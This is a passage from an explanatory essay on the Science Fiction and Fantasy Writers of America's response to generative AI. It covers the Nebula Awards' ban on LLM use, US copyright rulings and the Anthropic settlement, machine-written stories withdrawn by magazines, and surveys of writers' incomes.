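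Minutes after he posted his column, SFWA emailed members to say it had changed the rules again. Ristau (2025), in *Amended Rules for the Nebula Awards*, wrote that SFWA "does not support the use of LLM generative models" in creative work, and that the board had amended the rules in two votes that day. Both changes came while nominations were open, when SFWA's rules require the board to make every attempt to avoid changes. The board apologised on 22 December. SFWA said it had wanted to inform voters about the many forms of LLM in use but had "actually made things worse". It added in the same message that works created by LLMs would not count towards membership either.

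The final wording, in SFWA's *Complete Nebula Awards® Rules*, excludes works written "either wholly or partially, by generative large language model (LLM) tools". Authors who used an LLM "at any point during the writing process" must disclose this when they accept a nomination, "and those works will be disqualified". The second provision is broader because the writing process can include research and planning that leave no machine-written words in the work.

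On the morning of 19 December, a 100,000-word novel with 5,000 words written by an LLM could have reached the ballot with a label, but by the evening the rules excluded it. The final rule also lacks the exemption for trivial contributions that the board had proposed in its October 2023 letter.

The rule also changed what happens to authors who disclose their use of AI. In 2023 the board had asked writers to be open about their tools and magazines to forgive honest mistakes. Under the first December rule, authors who disclosed LLM use would have stayed on the ballot and let the voters decide. Now disclosure leads only to disqualification. The publishing journalist Jane Friedman called this "punitive transparency" and argued in *Nebula Awards Prohibit LLM Use at Any Point During the Writing Process* (2025) that such policies encourage writers to lie if they think nobody can catch them.

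Friedman also quoted Kevin McLaughlin, president of the novelists' association NINC, who called the rule "purely performative". He said some authors had already used AI to draft traditionally published books without telling their publishers, and were unlikely to tell SFWA. This is a strong objection to relying on disclosure, but it also applies to the first rule, since a dishonest author could have avoided the label just as easily. The final rule at least removes works whose authors admit to using an LLM, which is what Sanford wanted.

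In an open letter at File 770, the writer Erin Underwood argued that some uses of AI should decide whether a work is eligible and others should have no bearing on it. She wanted the rules to allow for AI built into everyday software. Her critics replied that writers can turn most of those features off, and that each exception would lead to demands for another. The letter had drawn nearly 150 comments by the end of the year.

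### The 2026 guidance

SFWA answered some of these questions in February 2026 with examples of what the rule covers. Authors may not paste AI-generated text into a draft or use generative AI to produce any draft language. They also may not use it to make a passage more aggressive, imitate another writer's style or rewrite sentences for consistency. Spellcheckers, rule-based editing tools and database searches are generally acceptable, as are accessibility tools that don't do anything the rule prohibits.

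This is close to the limit SFPA set for poets in 2024. The examples do not settle every case. An author who asks a chatbot for plot ideas and then writes every sentence herself has done nothing on the forbidden list, but she has arguably used an LLM during the writing process. SFWA reported that the Authors Guild, which certifies books as human-written, allows minimal use of AI, but SFWA made no such allowance for the Nebulas.

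The guidance restores some of the trust that the 2023 board had asked for. SFWA admitted that nobody can perfectly determine whether an author used an LLM, and said it would support authors' "good faith statements". An author who disagrees with the Nebula commissioner can appeal to a committee of three and then to the board. These measures protect people against false accusations, but do not forgive an author who admits using a forbidden feature by mistake. SFWA has a reasonable case for being stricter here than in 2023, because a magazine editor can ask for a rewrite before publication, while a story up for a Nebula is already in print and competing for one of six places.

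The survey that SFWA opened with its apology had drawn 1,930 responses by 9 February. Respondents chose among six positions, ranging from the view that writers have no ethical use for LLMs to accepting them anywhere in the creative process. Anyone could answer, so we can't tell from the responses what share of SFWA's members held each view. SFWA said it cared less about scientific accuracy than about the information. It also used some loaded wording, such as when it asked writers whether their work had appeared in "stolen data sets".

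One respondent, a reader who is not an SFWA member, published his answers in *Answering the SFWA's Survey on LLM Use in Industry*. He chose the option that writers have no ethical use for LLMs, but explained that his view fell between that and the next option. He turned off every new AI feature he could, but used speech-to-text software and checked the results. He thought much of the argument came from using one word, "AI", for very different technologies. In June 2023, SFWA's board had promised to help define the terms, and its Emerging Technology Committee was still preparing a table of them in February 2026.

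Translunar Travelers Lounge's *TTL's Statement on AI Generated Stories* (2026) reports that the magazine's editors learned on 6 July of accusations that an author in their February issue had used generative AI and several pseudonyms to sell stories around the genre. They investigated and found that she had broken their guidelines in several ways, including by submitting more than one story in the same period under different names. They removed her story from their website and barred her from submitting again. Editors can prove multiple submissions from their own records, but it is much harder to prove that a machine wrote a particular passage. The Nebula commissioner would face that problem whenever an accused author denied using AI.

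## What the evidence shows on permission, submissions and income

On 30 October 2023, the day SFWA's board sent its letter to the Copyright Office, two other groups gave the Office very different advice. Authors Alliance, a nonprofit for authors who want their work to reach a wide audience, argued that training a model on books is fair use, mainly because a developer uses a book for a different purpose from the author's, which courts call a transformative use. It also thought a model was very unlikely to hurt sales of the books it had learned from, a claim SFWA disputed in its second filing. It said judges should consider only the market for the particular book in the lawsuit, not the markets for the author's other books or similar work by other people.

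Authors Alliance also opposed licensing schemes. It said training sets were too large for developers to seek permission for every work, most rights holders might be impossible to find, and no suitable organisation existed to run a collective licence. It had also heard from authors who used generative AI for brainstorming, late-stage editing and marketing copy. In the Library Copyright Alliance's *LCA Comments on the Inquiry Concerning AI and Copyright* (2023), US libraries also told the Office that Congress did not need to amend the Copyright Act to deal with AI.

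Much of the dispute with SFWA is over what counts as harm. The flood of bad stories that SFWA described hardly matters if judges look only at sales of the copied book, but it could decide the case if they look at the whole market for books of that kind.

### The 2025 rulings

Two federal judges in San Francisco ruled on AI training within two days of each other in June 2025. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup decided that Anthropic had made fair use of the three plaintiffs' books when it trained its chatbot Claude. But he found that the company had violated authors' rights by saving more than seven million pirated books to a "central library", as Reuters reported in Claims Journal's *Judge Approves Anthropic's $1.5B Settlement of Copyright Lawsuit* (2026). In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta against thirteen authors. According to PayAuthors' *Kadrey v. Meta*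 (2026), he considered Meta's use so transformative that the authors needed to win clearly on market harm, and they had offered no evidence of it.

Alsup's ruling on training doesn't bind other judges, because he is a trial judge, so Anthropic's deputy general counsel overstated its force in telling Reuters that it "remains the law today". The Authors Guild's *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement* explains that Alsup let the three authors represent a wider class only on piracy, so his ruling on training applies to no other authors. SFWA's *Emerging Tech Resources* was more accurate in telling writers that courts had "tentatively" treated training on legally acquired work as fair use.

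No higher court has reviewed either decision. The Kadrey authors asked in June 2026 for permission to appeal early, but Chhabria told them in July to wait until he could send the question to the appeals court with other cases in a "tidy package", according to Law360's *Kadrey et al v. Meta Platforms, Inc*. They are still pursuing a separate claim that Meta uploaded pirated copies of their books to other people while downloading them.

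The first US appeals court to consider AI training and fair use ruled against the developer on 29 September 2026, as reported in Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win*. Ross Intelligence had used headnotes, the short legal summaries in the Westlaw database, to build a competing search tool. Copyright owners hope the reasoning will carry over to chatbots. Madigan (2026) argued that it should in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, written for the Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners. In Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026), Dave Hansen called the decision a disservice to fair use. The decision may not help novelists much. The judges stressed that this was not a generative AI case, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content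 Fight*, and Ross was competing directly with Westlaw.

### Market dilution

Alsup and Chhabria disagreed about market dilution, the legal argument closest to SFWA's. A developer might train a model on a fantasy romance, and people might then use the model to publish thousands of cheap ones. Some readers would buy those instead, so the original would sell fewer copies, even though none of the new books repeated a sentence from it. Alsup did not think copyright protects an author against this. He compared the complaint to objecting that schools create more competition by teaching children to write well. Chhabria rejected the comparison because one person with a model can produce countless books in very little time. He thought authors who had evidence of dilution could win a case with this argument.

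The Copyright Office had taken a similar view in May 2025, in a pre-publication version of its report on training. It concluded that some training is fair use and some isn't, and that courts should count dilution as a market harm, though it acknowledged that this was new legal ground. It advised the government to let voluntary licensing develop before intervening. Judges may consider the report but do not have to follow it.

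SFWA's letter had described the same flood twenty months before Chhabria's ruling, but its argument fits the dilution theory only in part. The theory is a better argument for paying established novelists than for protecting newcomers, because it protects the market for works that a developer has copied. SFWA thought beginners would suffer most, and many of them had published nothing to copy. An editor's wasted hours don't reduce the sales of any particular book either. It is also unclear whether unlicensed copying causes the flood, since a model trained entirely on licensed novels could produce just as many bad ones.

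Law360's *IP Notebook* still described the dilution theory as "unsettled" in autumn 2026. The Kadrey plaintiffs' request for an early appeal did not challenge Judge Chhabria's finding that they had too little evidence of dilution. It asked instead about Meta's downloading from pirate libraries, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Kadrey asks Judge Chhabria to certify for interlocutory appeal to 9th Circuit* (2026).

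### The Anthropic settlement

Anthropic was due to stand trial over the pirated copies in December 2025, with possible damages in the hundreds of billions of dollars. It agreed to pay $1.5 billion instead, the largest known settlement of a US copyright case. Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín gave final approval on 20 July 2026 and rejected objections that the sum was too small. Each book on the list earns about $3,000. The Authors Guild's *Court Grants Final Approval* puts this at four times the legal minimum of $750 for ordinary infringement.

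Authors began receiving the money in the week of 23 November. The first instalment was $2,203.56 a book, about 70% of the total. Anthropic must pay the rest within thirty days of its stock market listing, which *Anthropic's $1.5 Billion Copyright Payout Begins* (Faisal, 2026) dates to 19 November.

Authors who own all the rights, including most self-published ones, keep the whole settlement payment. Otherwise the default is an equal split with the publisher, which leaves a novelist with about $1,500. Doctorow had warned that stronger copyright mostly benefits publishers, and many authors felt the same when the publisher Bloomsbury announced it expected $21 million for 14,087 titles. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) collected some of their angry replies. Faisal reports that Wizards of the Coast, by contrast, is giving the writers its share of about $1.2 million for some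 400 *Dungeons & Dragons* books that it owns outright.

The settlement covers 482,460 works, far fewer than the seven million files in Anthropic's library. To qualify, a book had to have an ISBN or Amazon's equivalent and be registered with the Copyright Office in time. Some authors' books were excluded because their publishers had failed to register them, and Macmillan has offered to compensate its affected authors. Short stories that appeared only in online magazines did not qualify, although SFWA had complained in 2023 that AI companies were exploiting magazines that offered stories free to readers.

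Rights holders claimed 440,490 of the works, or 91%, which is good evidence against the argument that developers could never find the people they would need to ask for permission. The evidence is not conclusive, because registered books with ISBNs are among the easiest works to trace and the claimants had a reason to come forward.

For SFWA, the settlement provides payment without consent. Anthropic had already used the books, and the settlement bound every eligible author who did not opt out. It also compensates authors only for piracy, so under Alsup's ruling a developer that buys one copy of each novel and trains on it could still owe the authors nothing.

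### What became of SFWA's four proposals

None of the four proposals in the October 2023 letter has become US law in the form the board wanted. The first, disclosure of AI text to publishers and readers, has partly become common practice. SFWA reports that most publishers and awards now ask authors to declare that they have not used AI in ways the rules forbid. Readers usually don't see these declarations. The label they are most likely to see is the Authors Guild's, which marks books written by humans.

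The Copyright Office already had a rule similar to the second proposal when SFWA wrote. Since March 2023, the Office has told applicants to identify any AI-generated material that is more than trivial and exclude it from the registration, but it does not ask for a percentage. The novelist with 5,000 machine-written words would exclude those words from the registration and register the other 95,000.

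She would not have to prove, as the third proposal would require, that the model's developer had licensed its training data, and her book would not be presumed to infringe. The 2025 rulings make a rule like the third proposal less likely, since it would presume infringement where both judges had found fair use.

The fourth proposal, a collective licence for authors who opt in, still has support. SFWA belongs to the Authors Coalition, which has 23 member organisations, and says many of them want a system like ASCAP's for licensing musical performances. They are lobbying for the federal law it would need. SFWA also expected the Anthropic settlement to become a model for others. More settlements would make piracy more expensive but would not give authors the right to refuse.

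### The withdrawn stories of July 2026

In 2023, SFWA's board told the Copyright Office that AI-written stories were far from publishable, and editors agreed. By July 2026, magazines had published some. The fiction podcast Cast of Wonders withdrew work on 7 July and Apex did the same on 10 July, in the days after the accusations reached *Translunar Travelers Lounge*. SFWA's own magazine, *Planetside*, had to take work down too. Kate Ristau, SFWA's president, told members about it in a mid-July letter, *Our Heads Are Better Than AI*.

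Ristau explained that the scammers get into one publication and then use that credit to get into others. This works because editors have long taken previous sales as a sign that a writer is genuine. *Planetside* was dealing with people who had already fooled other major publications. "The old model of trusting in legitimate writing credits needs adjustment," she wrote.

We cannot tell from these cases how much machine-written fiction magazines publish, because editors withdraw only the stories that somebody notices. But the cases show that the danger has changed. In 2023 an experienced reader could quickly reject most of the fakes, and the harm came from their number. Now an editor may buy one in good faith and give it a place that a person's story could have had. The board's 2023 argument that developers would owe authors even if AI fiction became acceptable to readers no longer depends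 on a prediction.

Editors have not agreed on a remedy. *Planetside* is changing how it verifies authors and trains its editors. Some magazines run submissions through AI detectors to spare their volunteers, but leave the final decision to a person. Ristau also referred members to two posts Clarke published on 14 and 15 July, one with recommendations for readers and the other with recommendations for editors.

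SFWA's Emerging Technology Committee has compared the main methods of checking whether a writer used AI, and its assessment is discouraging. It considers author declarations cheap and safe but inaccurate, since they depend on the author's honesty. Detectors flag some human work as AI and miss some AI work, and a dishonest sender can use them to test and improve a fake before submitting it. The committee thinks that software which records a writer at work is probably accurate, but the writer has to use it throughout and often pay for it. Certification schemes that ask for identity documents can confirm that an author exists, but not how they wrote the story. Such checks would help against one person using several pseudonyms, which is the offence *Translunar Travelers Lounge* could prove, but not against someone who submits a chatbot's work under their real name.

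Like Clarke in 2023, Ristau ruled out blacklisting writers by region, saying it "degrades and diminishes our community". A regional ban would punish people for where they live and do nothing about cheats elsewhere. SFWA has a similar worry about detectors and editors who go by instinct, because both can wrongly flag the prose of people writing in a second language.

### Writers' income

The evidence on income is mostly self-reported by writers. *Precarity and Solidarity* (Lamb, Brown and Grossman, 2024), presented at the AI conference IJCAI in 2025, draws on a May 2024 survey of 137 people who had ever been paid for fiction, and uses 129 of the responses. The sample reflects its recruitment through writers' online groups and Lamb's Bluesky account. About 63% of respondents were queer and 62% disabled or neurodivergent, compared with 12% and 11% in a 2023 Authors Guild survey, although the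 two surveys asked about disability differently. People with strong feelings about AI may also have been more likely to respond.

The median respondent earned $1,500 a year from writing. The mean was much higher, at $14,665, because a handful of writers earned six-figure sums. The Authors Guild's median was $2,000, so the sample looks fairly typical, at least on income. An author's half of one Anthropic payment is roughly what the median respondent made from writing in a year.

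Of the writers who were both queer and disabled, 72% expected generative AI's effect over the next five years to be very negative, compared with 52% of the other writers surveyed. The first group also earned much less, with a median of $695.50 against $3,000. These results give some support to SFWA's claim that marginalised writers are more exposed, but Lamb and colleagues did not find that AI had caused the income gap.

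Respondents were gloomier about other writers than about themselves. Across both groups, about 54% said that making money had become harder for writers in general over the previous five years, and only 4% said it had become easier. For their own earnings, 35% said harder and 23% said easier. These answers are better evidence, because people know their own income, but we can learn little about AI from them, since ChatGPT had existed for only eighteen months of the five years. Fewer than a quarter of respondents expected AI to be entirely or mostly responsible for future changes in publishing.

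A larger survey by Clementine Collett of the University of Cambridge had similar results. Of the 258 published novelists she asked in 2025, 39% said generative AI had already reduced their income, and 85% expected it to do so in future. The reported losses deserve more weight than the forecasts, but a novelist whose royalties fall can rarely tell whether the cause was machine-written books, a weak cover or a change at Amazon. The thirteen authors who sued Meta could not show such a loss in court either, though they had concentrated on other arguments.

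Writers' earnings were falling long before ChatGPT appeared at the end of 2022. Lamb and colleagues cite the Authors Guild's finding that the median income of full-time writers fell by 60% between 2006 and 2022. Their respondents also blamed publishers that drop authors after one book sells poorly and expect them to do their own marketing.

Magazines have also had more than one problem. The publisher Bards and Sages cited AI when it announced its closure in March 2024, a loss for the writers who sold to it. *The Dark* cut its rate from six cents a word to five and began running reprints alongside new stories. The writer who told the researchers about this blamed the changes on Amazon, which had closed its service for selling magazine subscriptions.
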